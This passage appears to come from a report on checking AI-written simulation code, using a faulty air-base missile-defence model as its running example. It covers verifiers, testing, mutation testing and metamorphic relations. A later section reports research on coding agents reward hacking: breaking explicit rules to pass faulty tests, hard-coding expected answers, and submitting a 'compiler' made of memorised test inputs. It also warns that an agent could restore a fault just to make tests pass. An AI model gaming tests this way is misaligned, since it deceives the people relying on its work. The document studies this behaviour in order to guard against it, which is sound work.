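With the requirement written down, a checker can compare it with the code directly. Four batteries fire 64 shots, so the program should make 64 random draws to decide hits. The faulty program makes 40, one for each missile. With two batteries, the number of leakers does not reveal the fault, but the number of draws does, because the program still makes 40 draws for 32 shots.

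Counting the draws would not catch a program that reset its random-number generator to the same starting value before each shot. Such a program would make 64 draws and get the same number every time. The requirement therefore has to include the word "independent", and a checker has to confirm that the draws are independent as well as count them.

The requirement would also reject some correct programs. A programmer could make one draw per missile and compare it with 0.3 for a missile that faces one shot and 0.09 for a missile that faces two. The expected number of leakers would be right, but the program would break the rule. The ministry could avoid this by specifying only the probabilities. For code that nobody has read in full, though, the stricter rule seems better, because a checker can confirm that the code follows it by reading a few lines.

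### Short inputs to a trusted engine

Working through 60,000 lines in this way would take a very long time, partly because there are countless ways to write each rule in Python. The job is much smaller if the AI writes only a declarative input, a short file that lists what to simulate, and an engine that people have already checked does the computing. For the air base, the file might contain this:

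```
missiles: 40
batteries: 4
interceptors_per_battery: 16
hit_probability: 0.7
draws: one_per_shot
```

A program can read these five lines and compare each one with the specification. The AI cannot misplace the draw, because the loop over shots is in the engine. It can still write 14 instead of 16, or omit the last line so that the engine uses a default, but the comparison finds both errors. However, the ministry can simulate only what the engine's builders provided for, and someone must have verified the engine. GenWar Sim has this structure, with AFSIM as the engine.

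In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks*, Monks, Harper and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on simulations of queues, such as callers waiting for a nurse. One AI model turned a diagram, usually drawn by hand, into a written description. A second model turned the description into JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Software checked the JSON against a schema, a list of permitted fields and values, and sent any errors back to the AI for correction. Finally, a conventional program with fixed rules built the simulator, so the same JSON always produced the same simulator.

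The researchers ran the whole process 50 times on each of eight diagrams, without human help, and got the expected simulation in 388 of 400 runs. For the most complex diagram, which had ten stages, 45 of 50 runs succeeded. When they tested the steps separately, all the errors came from reading the diagram, most often from getting the routes between stages wrong. The AI wrote correct JSON every time it was given a correct description.

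A schema can catch only some kinds of error. In the call-centre example, 40 per cent of callers go on to a nurse and 60 per cent leave. The schema requires the two shares to add up to one, so it would not catch the error if the AI swapped them. Monks and colleagues therefore want a person to inspect the description and the JSON before anyone runs the simulation. A person can realistically inspect a page of JSON, but not 60,000 lines of Python.

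The benefit depends on who writes the code that connects the input to the engine. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (Stürmer, Knack and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models wrote this code, which translates a list of pumps, pipes and valves into a simulation using either WNTR, a Python library for water networks, or Modelica, a language for systems of equations. WNTR and Modelica are established tools, but the translation code was new.

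In the best set-up, an AI agent kept revising its code until it ran. About 92 per cent of its Modelica functions then ran in a typical attempt. A component counted as correct if its simulated readings stayed within 5 per cent of the reference, and no Modelica component did. With WNTR, about 94 per cent of the functions ran and on average 37.5 per cent of the components were correct, with large differences between attempts. The agent fixed missing brackets and wrong argument names, but not wrong units or a badly chosen type of valve, because its only test was whether the code ran. The percentages are rough because the study used just three water networks and four Modelica systems, but the gap between code that ran and code that was correct is very large.

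### Rebuilding the equations from the input file

A declarative input also allows a more thorough check. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works out from an input file which equations the simulation will solve. The input files are for MOOSE, an open-source platform for simulating heat flow, stress in materials and similar processes. The paper's benchmark, MooseBench, consists of 220 simulation requests in ordinary engineering language, each with an expert-written reference input file.

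A MOOSE input file is a list of objects. For a heated metal plate, it might include one object for conduction through the metal, one for the heater, and one for an edge held at a fixed temperature. Each type of object always contributes the same term or condition to the problem. The verifier, which contains no AI, uses this to work backwards in four steps:

1. It looks up each object in a table to find the term that the object contributes.
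2. It fills in the coefficients, such as the conductivity of the metal, from elsewhere in the file. It also records the boundary conditions (what happens at the edges), the starting values, and whether the problem changes over time.
3. It puts the result into a standard form, so that a term split into two halves counts the same as the whole term.
4. It compares the result, item by item, with the equations in the expert's reference.

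The verifier compares the code with the specification without running the simulation, and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. An item is satisfied if the code and the specification agree, which for numbers means to within one part in a million, and violated if they differ. It is unresolved if the verifier cannot determine whether they agree, for instance because an object is missing from its table. In one report, the verifier marked a diffusion coefficient as violated because it was 1 instead of 30, and marked a boundary condition as unresolved because it did not support that type. A file counts as satisfied only if every item is satisfied and the verifier could read everything in the file. Without the unresolved verdict, the verifier would have to mark unfamiliar items as either satisfied or violated, and some errors would be marked as satisfied.

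Song and colleagues first gave three models only the requests. Between 41 and 60 per cent of the files that ran contained at least one violation. In a later round, each model wrote its own version of the specification before writing the file. The table gives the main results.

| Model | Wrote a specification first | Files that ran, of 220 | Violated | Only unresolved items | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
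| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 145 | 59 (41%) | 27 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 112 | 66 (59%) | 13 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 91 | 55 (60%) | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 132 | 75 (57%) | 18 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 143 | 97 (68%) | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | 133 | 40 (30%) | 18 | 75 |

Writing a specification first barely changed GPT-5.4's violation rate, presumably because the model had no more information than before. GPT-6 Sol is a newer model but had the highest rate in the table. GPT-6.1 Terra did much better, but nearly a third of its files that ran still described the wrong problem.

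These rates are probably higher than a careful user would see. The researchers took one answer per request and switched off extended reasoning in the OpenAI models. The standard for "ran" was also lenient, since a file could pass by running for two seconds without an error. But among the first three models' files that ran to the end, 39 to 56 per cent contained a violation, so the lenient standard explains little of the problem.

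A violation might not change the answer. To find out, the researchers ran the first three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the expert's. Many files failed or used a different region or time span, which left 63 files with violations to compare. Of these, 56 were off by more than 1 per cent, and the typical error was about twice the size of the correct values. Of the 48 files that satisfied every check, only 6 were off by more than 1 per cent. In two of those six, both the AI's file and the expert's divided the object into pieces too coarse for an accurate answer. The verifier does not check for this, so a file that satisfies every check can still give a wrong result.

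### Checking the checker

These results depend on the verifier being right, and the researchers tested it in two ways. First, they rewrote the expert files without changing the physics, for example by renaming variables or reordering blocks. The verifier's verdict stayed the same for all 962 rewrites. A simpler program that compared the files object by object raised a false alarm on 742 of them, often enough that users would soon learn to ignore it.

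Then they made 1,313 changes that did alter the physics, such as deleting a term or doubling a coefficient. The verifier accepted none of these changes. It flagged 1,286 as violations in the right place, marked 9 as unresolved, and could no longer rebuild an equation in the other 18 cases. The researchers also ran a sample of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 rewrites gave the same solution as before, and 75 of the 80 comparable physics changes gave a different one.

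This is strong evidence that the verifier notices when a file differs from its reference, but not that the references are right. During the study, Song and colleagues found and corrected errors in 34 of their 220 references, or about 15 per cent. Experts wrote these specifications for a benchmark, without having to estimate enemy forces or meet a ministry's deadline, so the air-base specification deserves at least as much suspicion.

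### When the specification is wrong

In normal use there is no expert reference, so the obvious substitute is to have the AI write a specification from the request, check the file against it, and have the AI correct any differences. Song and colleagues tried this with seven models. Each model started from the same file and either reviewed its own work or received the verifier's report. The researchers scored the results against the expert's reference, with 1 as a perfect score.

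Three models did significantly worse with the verifier's report than with self-review. GPT-5.4 scored 0.811 at first, 0.815 after self-review and 0.778 with the report. It had misread some of the requests when writing its specification. The verifier correctly reported where the code differed from that specification, and GPT-5.4 then changed correct code to match it. The same thing happened in 28 of the 35 cases where the report made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse. GPT-6 Sol and one small model did better with the report than with self-review, and the difference for the remaining two models was too small to be clear.

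To confirm the cause, the researchers took the three models that had done worse and corrected a third of the errors in their specifications, then two thirds, then all they could. The report became more useful at every step. After the last round of corrections, GPT-5.4 scored 0.864 with the report and 0.826 with self-review, and the other two models also did better with the report.

The same thing could happen at the air base. Suppose the simulator's code is correct, but an AI reads the analyst's vague prompt and writes "one draw per missile" into the specification. An accurate checker would flag the correct code, and the AI would create the fault by moving the draw out of the loop. The program would run normally before and after the change. A person who understands the decision therefore has to approve the specification before any automatic repair begins. Formal proofs have the same limitation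 because they also compare the code with a specification.

### From physics files to combat models

MOOSE suits this kind of checking unusually well. Its equations are sums of separate terms, so the order of the objects in the file makes no difference, and the verifier is right to ignore it. The fault in the air-base code lies entirely in the order, so a verifier that ignored order there would accept the faulty code.

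Song and colleagues expect their method to work for other simulation languages that write equations term by term. A combat simulator in Python is a much harder case because no table can assign each line a fixed meaning. A line's effect depends on the loop it is in, the conditions around it, and quantities that change during the run, such as the number of interceptors remaining.

Scenario files are closer to MOOSE inputs, because they mostly list platforms, sensors, weapons and their settings. If the planner had approved a list of settings that included the radars, a checker could compare the file with that list and catch the mistranslated patrol described earlier. Behaviour scripts fall somewhere in between. A team could write a rule such as "approach any hostile force within 20 km" in a table of conditions and actions instead of in Python, and a program could then check it. But such a table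 quickly becomes hard to manage once a unit's behaviour depends on what it did earlier.

The violation rates from MooseBench should not be used as estimates for combat models, which involve different languages and different kinds of mistake. The more general findings are more likely to apply to them. In two separate studies, on different simulation tools, AI-written code often ran while modelling the wrong system. The verifier's report made some files worse for a reason that isn't specific to physics, which is that any checker relying on a mistaken specification will flag correct code as wrong.

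Some evidence comes from Frontlines of Rasputitsa, a wargame trial that NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran in November 2025. Language models applied the game's rules themselves instead of writing code to do it. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, the AI played the whole game alone and told a coherent story, but made critical errors of procedure. In the second, it worked with people and explained the rules well, but was less accurate at carrying them out. In the third, the organisers supplied the rules in structured formats and schemas, and the AI followed them significantly better and gave clearer rulings.

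The centre's article gives no error rates, and part of the improvement in the third phase may have come from experience gained in the first two. But the result fits the experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, in which people also got better results from the AI after writing the rules out.

The ministry could put the air base scenario in a declarative file and keep the 150 adjudication functions as the engine. A program could then check the file in seconds, but the misplaced draw would be in the engine, so someone would still have to compare those functions with the specification.

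## Running tests: what a pass shows and how to test the tests

A test runs some code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Testing takes much less work than having a person compare 150 adjudication functions with the specification, because a computer can repeat thousands of tests after every change. DoD's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* tells software teams to check AI-generated output with "both traditional and AI-aware test harnesses". A harness is the software that runs the tests. The traditional tests follow a usual order, and the faulty air-base program would pass most of them.

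### The ordinary sequence

Building a program means assembling its files and the libraries it needs into something a computer can run. For a Python program such as the air-base simulator, this step finds missing files and broken syntax. Running the program then finds crashes, endless loops and impossible operations such as division by zero, but only in the lines the run reaches. If the code for runway damage contains a misspelled name, the error will not appear until a run in which a simulated missile hits the runway.

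A unit test checks one function by itself. For the code that decides whether shots hit, the obvious test uses one missile and one interceptor, and the faulty code passes it. If a tester sends one missile against two interceptors 1,000 times, the missile should get through about 90 times under the specification, but it gets through about 300 times in the faulty code. The correct count typically varies by chance by about 9 in either direction, so a test that accepts anything from 60 to 120 would easily catch the fault. The tester has to think of trying two interceptors and take the expected answer from the specification.

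Regression tests catch accidental changes by comparing the program's output with output saved from an earlier version. But suppose the AI runs the four-battery attack, saves the average of 12.0 leakers, and writes a test that checks for this number. The test will pass as long as the fault remains. If a programmer later moves the random draw to the right place, the average falls to about 6.96 and the test fails, so the correction looks like a new fault. An AI agent told to make every test pass might then put the original fault back.

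Regression tests of a simulation usually fix the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its random draws. Two runs with the same seed should give identical results. If they differ, something else, such as the computer's clock, is affecting the simulation. Harmless edits can also change the results. If the whole simulator draws from one sequence of random numbers, one more draw in the radar code shifts every later number, including those that decide the outcomes of shots. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) describes a factory simulator that avoids this by giving each source of randomness its own sequence. Adding a machine then doesn't change the draws for the others.

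In property-based testing, the tester states a rule and a tool generates many random inputs in search of one that breaks it. One rule for the air base is that the missiles that get through plus the missiles destroyed must equal the number that attacked. This would catch a program that counted a missile twice, but the faulty program satisfies it. The specification supplies a better rule, that a missile facing *n* shots gets through with probability 0.3ⁿ. The faulty program breaks this rule as soon as the tool tries *n* = 2. Metamorphic relations extend the method to rules that link two runs.

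AI agents can write such rules fairly well from good documentation. *PBT-Bench* (2026) contains 100 problems based on 40 Python libraries, with planted bugs that the libraries' own tests miss. The best agent found 83 per cent of the bugs. The combined tests from sixteen pairings of model and prompt reliably found 99.5 per cent, so asking several models for rules may be worthwhile.

### Errors that survive a build and a run

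Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also measured how many errors remain in an AI-written simulation that builds and runs. They wrote 18 tasks, from a single machine to production lines described in published data, and a reference model for each. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, received each task as a short text and built the simulation without human help. In all but 27 attempts, an automatic check built the simulation and ran it briefly, and would have rejected it if it had produced an error or come to a standstill.

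The researchers then ran each finished simulation and its reference model 100 times. They counted a simulation as valid if its averages were within 5 per cent of the reference model's for output rates and for how busy the machines and workers were, and within 15 per cent for queues and waiting times. They set these limits before the main experiment.

Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid simulation and 6 hit a cap on the amount of text the AI could process. The other 30 produced a simulation that ran normally but gave wrong answers. The build-and-run check rejected none of the simulations, presumably because the agents had already repaired whatever visibly broke, leaving only faults that caused no visible error.

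Half of the 30 errors were the same mistake. When a worker took a break, the AI's code stopped the machines but left the worker assigned to a half-finished part. The simulation so counted the break as work, and reported that the worker was busy 94 per cent of the time instead of 88. The output rate and the queues were correct, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the error.

Nine more errors came from a task that said demand had doubled. The starting model already included the increase, but all nine attempts doubled demand again. Two attempts at another task read minutes as hours and reported an output rate 60 times too low. They still found the best arrangement of storage space, so they would have supported the right decision.

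The researchers also planted 45 defects in correct simulations to see which defects different checks could catch. They compared the build-and-run check with the reference models and with eight checks of behaviour, such as whether parts disappear or a worker is busy at a stopped machine.

| Check | Flagged, of 30 silent errors | Flagged, of 45 planted defects | False alarms, of 207 valid simulations |
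|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Eight behaviour checks | 16 | 11 | 21 |
| Comparison with a reference model | 30, by definition | 32 | 0, by definition |

The four defects that the build-and-run check rejected were all missing connections that stopped a production line. Models with wrong capacities, routes or time units still ran. The figure of 16 for the behaviour checks probably overstates how well they work, because the researchers wrote those checks after seeing the errors.

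The tasks were small, and both AI models came from one company, so the 12 per cent rate of silent errors is a poor guide to the rate in a combat simulator. The finding that a build-and-run check misses errors is more likely to apply, because the faulty air-base program also builds and runs.

A reference model can itself be wrong. In a larger trial, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a published simulation of a welding workshop. Three versions it wrote in Python agreed with each other but were about 6 per cent slower than the published one. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira traced the difference to an error in the published model, in which one job occupied the wrong crane. After they corrected the crane rule and the description given to the AI, nine new AI-built versions came within 0.4 per cent of the corrected model. Agreement between AI-built versions is weak evidence by itself, however, because all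 nine attempts at the doubled-demand task contained the same mistake.

### When the same AI writes the code and its tests

The ministry is unlikely to pay people to write tests for all 3,000 functions, so it may have the AI that wrote the code write the tests too. But if the AI treats one draw per missile as correct, it will probably write a test that expects 300 leakers in 1,000 when each missile faces two interceptors, and the faulty code will pass.

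*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five AI models and three collections of small Python tasks, using only faulty programs that still passed at least half of the reference tests. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with about 25 per cent when the model wrote them in a new conversation and saw only the task description. When the models could see the code, asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not eliminate this difference.

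In both conditions the tests executed more than 95 per cent of the lines on average. Programmers often use this share, called line coverage, to judge whether they have tested enough. Line coverage would be misleading for the air base, because every simulated attack executes the misplaced draw.

A second experiment helps to explain the low detection rates. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 AI-written programs with hard-to-find faults. AI-written tests included an input that produced a wrong result for about a third of the programs, but detected the fault in only 1 to 2 per cent. The tests often had suitable inputs but inadequate expected answers. When the researchers hid the code and had the models write new expected answers from the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6 percentage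 points on average.

Both experiments used mostly small, cheap models and deliberately excluded easy faults, so stronger models would probably do better. Other studies have found that AI-written tests compare well with human ones. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found them no weaker on four measures. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by three AI agents caught between 55 and 75 per cent of planted faults, compared with 57 per cent for human-written tests. But such studies usually plant faults in working code, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues started with code that was already wrong. An AI that tests correct code well can still copy the mistake in faulty code into its tests.

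The remedy is for someone else to write the tests from the specification, without seeing the code. For the 150 adjudication functions, the ministry could ask a person who knows air defence to write them. For the rest, it could use a different AI model in a fresh session but should not expect those tests to be complete.

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for full sets of tests. The researchers then ran the tests on versions of each application that broke a single requirement. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5 per cent of the broken versions, although 96 per cent of its tests were valid, meaning that the correct application passed them. The agents were better at programming than at testing, and the best of them wrote applications from the same specifications that passed about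 93 per cent of the reference tests.

Many of the tests missed faults because they left out a combination of inputs. One specification required a command to accept several files, and the broken version ignored the second file. A test with one file missed this fault, which a test with two files caught. The air-base fault is very similar, since the program ignores the effect of the second interceptor.

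### When the AI aims at the tests

An AI agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. About 7 per cent of agents working alone broke the rule. When agents worked in teams and were also told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent broke it in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

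These rates are for one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test. Every problem was set up so that correct code would fail a test, so the rates do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But correct code would also fail a regression test that requires 12.0 leakers, so an agent working on the simulation would face the same situation.

AI agents seem much more likely to write the expected test answers directly into their programs when the tests are faulty or unclear. *EvilGenie* (2025) measured how often three commercial agents did this. The rate was at most 2.1 per cent on clear problems and between 22 and 44 per cent on ambiguous ones, where the tests rejected some solutions that a reader could consider correct. Those agents are a year old, but a clear specification and correct tests are sensible precautions with newer ones too.

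The usual safeguard is to hide some of the tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 large programming tasks, including writing a database and an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

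Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too harsh. One agent submitted a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But in other cases the agents built features that worked separately and failed together, which could easily be a mistake rather than cheating. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. The cause matters less to the ministry than the fact that passing the visible tests was weak evidence that a large program worked.

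The air-base fault also appears only in a combination. The program correctly allots interceptors and decides a single shot, but goes wrong when several shots share a missile. The ministry could keep a set of combined tests where the coding agent cannot read them, and report only how many failed. Once someone shows the agent a failing test so it can repair the code, that test is no longer hidden, so the testers need to write a new one.

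### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing evaluates a set of tests by planting faults in the program and counting how many the tests catch. Each altered copy of the program is a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Tools usually make the alterations, for example by changing "less than" to "greater than" or deleting a line.

The table shows how this might work with three tests and four faults planted in a correct version of the air-base code. The two-battery test runs the forty-missile attack and checks that the average number of leakers is 17.6.

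| Planted fault | One missile, one interceptor | Two batteries | One missile, two interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors hit with probability 0.6 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Each battery holds 14 interceptors | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The program ignores every shot after the first | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| All spare interceptors go to one missile | Missed | Missed | Missed |

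The first two tests catch two of the four faults, and the third test catches one more. To catch the last fault, the ministry needs a test with several missiles and more interceptors than missiles. The four-battery attack would catch it, because correct code should average 6.96 leakers and the mutant averages about 11.7.

In practice the ministry would be altering a program that already contains the misplaced draw. Suppose the ministry has only the first two tests, and the tool makes a mutant that ignores every shot after the first. This mutant gives the same results as the faulty program on every input, because later shots already have no effect. A tester who tries to write a test that tells the two apart will fail, and could find the fault by asking why. But any program has some harmless mutants, so a busy tester might dismiss this one too.

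The computing time is manageable for the adjudication code. If the tests take a minute per mutant, testing one mutant for each of its 3,000 lines would take 50 hours on one computer or half an hour on a hundred.

When code is AI-written, a high mutation score is weaker evidence of good tests than it might seem. Hamidi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing tests from the same pool. Tests chosen for their mutation score exposed 32 per cent of the faulty programs, compared with 33 per cent for line coverage and 39 per cent for branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of each if-statement. Small automatic changes to the code apparently do not resemble the mistakes that AI models make, which often come from misreading the task. The ministry should therefore also plant faults based on the specification, at least one for each rule. Egashira and colleagues had AI agents make such faults,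 each meant to break a single requirement. For example, the rule that each shot has its own draw would lead to a mutant in which shots share a draw.

### What a long run without failures shows

Testers often also run a program many times and report that nothing went wrong. How much this shows depends on the number of runs. Suppose the program fails with probability *p* in each run, independently of the others. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs, set this probability to 5 per cent:

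(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* clean runs, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. If the probability were higher, *n* clean runs in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

If the ministry runs the air-base simulator 3,000 times without a crash, the probability of a crash is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, per run, but only if the runs resemble real use. If all 3,000 runs used four batteries, they show little about the code that handles six. If they all used the same random seed, they amount to one run. Crash-free runs also reveal almost nothing about sabotage that only a rare trigger activates.

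The rule also assumes that someone would notice a failure. Looking at single runs would reveal a crash but not the misplaced draw. The fault makes the average wrong, but no single result is clearly wrong, because a correct program also produces 12 or more leakers in about 3 per cent of four-battery attacks. The 3,000 clean runs are therefore no evidence that the program is free of this fault, which was present in all of them.

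*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a tester knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, there is only a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. By the paper's formula, after 3,000 runs without a crash, the ministry has a 60 per cent chance of completing the 2,000 it needs, 1,000 for each number of batteries, without one. A crash would at least be visible, but analysts should not simply drop the runs that crash, because if the program crashes mostly in heavy attacks, the remaining runs will understate the number of leakers.

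Finding and fixing faults through testing also improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on, because the common faults appear early and each remaining one appears only rarely. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

Testing of this kind is impractical for the most critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect one failure.

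The air-base simulator does not need that level of reliability, and a computer can run it thousands of times in a day. The difficulty is that testers must also "determine whether the program's answer is correct or incorrect", as Butler and Finelli briefly note. Testers can check the unit test with two interceptors by multiplying 0.3 by 0.3, but they have no such answer to compare with when they test the whole simulator, with terrain, decoys and the rest.

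## Testing when no one knows the right answer

The ministry will use the air-base simulator only to estimate how much difference two more batteries would make. Testers can learn a good deal about how the program makes that estimate without knowing the right answer. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, advises checking a model separately for each question it will be used to answer, and again after any change to the model.

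Testers can simplify the scenario until a formula gives the answer, check whether the results of two runs follow a rule that should link them, or test the particular change the decision-maker asks about.

### Simplified cases with a formula

Most simulators have settings that switch features off. With terrain, decoys, reloading and runway damage switched off, the air-base simulator should give a result that a person can work out. In an earlier tutorial, Sargent lists comparison with other valid models, including on simple cases, as a standard technique.

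Missile defence has a well-established formula for this. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) treats each attacking warhead as a separate trial. If shots are independent, the chance that a missile facing *n* shots gets through is 0.3ⁿ, as in the ministry's specification. The number of leakers then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin, which gives the spread between runs as well as the average.

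To use it, a tester could give each of four batteries 10 interceptors, so that each of the 40 missiles faces one shot, and then 20, so that each faces two. The expected numbers of leakers are

one shot each: 40 × 0.3 = 12.0

two shots each: 40 × 0.09 = 3.6.

The faulty program reports about 12.0 both times. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish this from the correct two-shot average of 3.6. If *W* missiles each get through with probability *q*, the standard deviation of the count, roughly the typical distance of one run from the average, is √(*W* × *q* × (1 − *q*)). With two shots at each missile, a correct program has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 1.8. Averaging 20 runs divides this by √20, giving a standard error of about 0.4. If the tester accepts any average within three standard errors of 3.6, from 2.4 to 4.8, a correct program will almost always pass.

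The faulty program's average is centred on 12.0 with a standard error of about 0.65, so the program would pass only if its average came out 11 standard errors too low. By contrast, by the rule of three, ruling out a rare crash takes thousands of clean runs. Smaller errors need more runs to detect, and a fault that shifted the average by only half a leaker would take about 200 to show clearly.

Testers can also switch some features back on and still calculate the answer with a formula. For example, if the radar never detects a missile, every shot at it is wasted, which Wilkening calls a common mode failure. If the defence tracks a missile with probability *t* and fires *n* shots at it, the missile gets through with probability 1 − *t* × (1 − 0.3ⁿ). With *t* = 0.9 and two shots at each missile, the expected number of leakers is 40 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.91) = 7.24.

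The same formula helps to explain why the faulty output looks plausible. If *t* is 0.7 and every interceptor hits, the formula gives 12.0 leakers for any number of shots. The faulty figures are therefore correct for a defence that fails to track 30 per cent of the missiles and hits all the others. An analyst who adjusted the inputs to fit the output would find a match, so testers should take the inputs from the specification before they run the program.

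The formula stops being useful when features interact, for example when missiles arrive in waves from behind a hill while the batteries reload. The AI may also have written separate code for the simple case. The tester should confirm that the simplified run uses the same adjudication functions as the full study, because otherwise a pass is no evidence that the full study's code works.

### Rules that link two runs

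A metamorphic relation links the outputs of two runs, and a tester can check it without knowing the right output of either. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) credits T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu with proposing this kind of testing in 1998, and gives squaring as an example. A tester can check that a program returns the same square for 8,317 and −8,317 without knowing what that square is. NASA, Google and Meta have used the method.

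The original paper, reissued as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), recommends building new tests from tests that have already passed, to find errors that the first tests missed. At the air base, the passing test with one interceptor can be used to build the test with two. Raunak and Olsen (2021) argue that the method suits both verification and validation of simulations. A relation taken from the specification tests the code (verification), and one taken from knowledge of real air defence tests the model (validation).

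The table applies four relations to the air-base simulator in its simplified form. All four are true of the specification.

| Relation | Leakers, correct code | Leakers, faulty code | Exposes the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the missiles leaves the average unchanged | 6.96 → 6.96 | 12.0 → 12.0 | No |
| Halving both missiles and batteries halves the leakers | 6.96 → 3.48 | 12.0 → 6.0 | No |
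| Going from four batteries to six never increases the leakers | 6.96 → 2.59 | 12.0 → 12.0 | No |
| Going from one shot per missile to two cuts the leakers to 30 per cent | 12.0 → 3.6 | 12.0 → 12.0 | Yes |

Most people would think of the relation about extra batteries first, and it concerns the decision the ministry has to make. The faulty program still satisfies it, because the relation only rules out an increase in the average and the program's average doesn't change. A program that ignored the number of batteries altogether would also satisfy it.

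*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves a similar result for AI-written programs that look for the cheapest or most profitable plan. Extra capacity can never make the best plan worse, but a program with the capacity fixed in its code also passes a test of that rule. Li and Hai fix this by setting the input to an extreme at which the result has to change. For example, if a factory needs some machine time to fill its orders, setting the machine time to zero should make every plan impossible. A program that still returns a plan has ignored the input.

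Raising an alarm whenever the result barely moves is simpler, but it produces many false alarms. Li and Hai compared this approach with their own on 326 correct models. Requiring the result to move by at least 5 per cent flagged 54.9 per cent of them, because a correct model's result does not change when the supply of something plentiful is cut. Li and Hai's own tests require a change only where they can prove that one must occur, and these flagged none.

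The same tests found 56.1 per cent of the main kinds of error that the researchers planted. They can miss an error where the program multiplies one input by the wrong constant, for example by reading minutes as hours, because every test that varies only that input can still pass. Swapping all the figures for two interchangeable items, such as two types of lorry, can expose this error, because the swap should not change the best result.

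The ministry should likewise require the simulation's output to change only where the specification guarantees a change. Adding a second interceptor that can reach its target must change the output by the amount given in the specification, but adding a battery on the far side of a mountain may correctly have no effect.

### When an AI writes the relations

AI systems can propose relations quickly, but many of the resulting tests raise false alarms. In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to write relations based on the specification of a simulator for a ship engine's oil-cooling system. One relation was that a higher engine load eventually raises the oil temperature. The AI then turned the relations into tests.

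A specialist judged the relations meaningful, but over ten sessions an average of 25.9 per cent of the tests failed on a simulator the researchers took to be correct. In several cases the output first moved in the expected direction and then settled at a value the test did not allow. The relation was reasonable as worded, but the AI had chosen unsuitable timings or tolerances. The tests that passed detected 56 per cent of the distortions the researchers made to recorded outputs. The researchers did not alter the code itself, so the detection rate for faults in the code might be higher or lower.

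False alarms can also lead an AI agent to change correct code. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that AI-written relations can be "plausible-sounding but logically invalid". It recommends that, before the relations are used, experts review them or testers check them against specifications and existing tests. The air-defence specialist who approves the ministry's specification could approve the relations at the same time.

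### The loan simulator that reproduced history

Organisations often judge a simulator by whether it reproduces recorded events, a test known as a history check. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) describe an AI-written simulator of loan applications that passed this check but still gave wrong answers.

In the records, every applicant spent one day completing a form. The program reproduced every recorded outcome in all four sets of records, and the platform that generated it gave it a perfect score and accepted it. But the code ignored the duration recorded for each applicant and used one day for everyone. When the researchers tested what would happen if one applicant finished in a second, the program's predicted finish was a full day late. The error also affected the results for other applicants waiting for the same staff.

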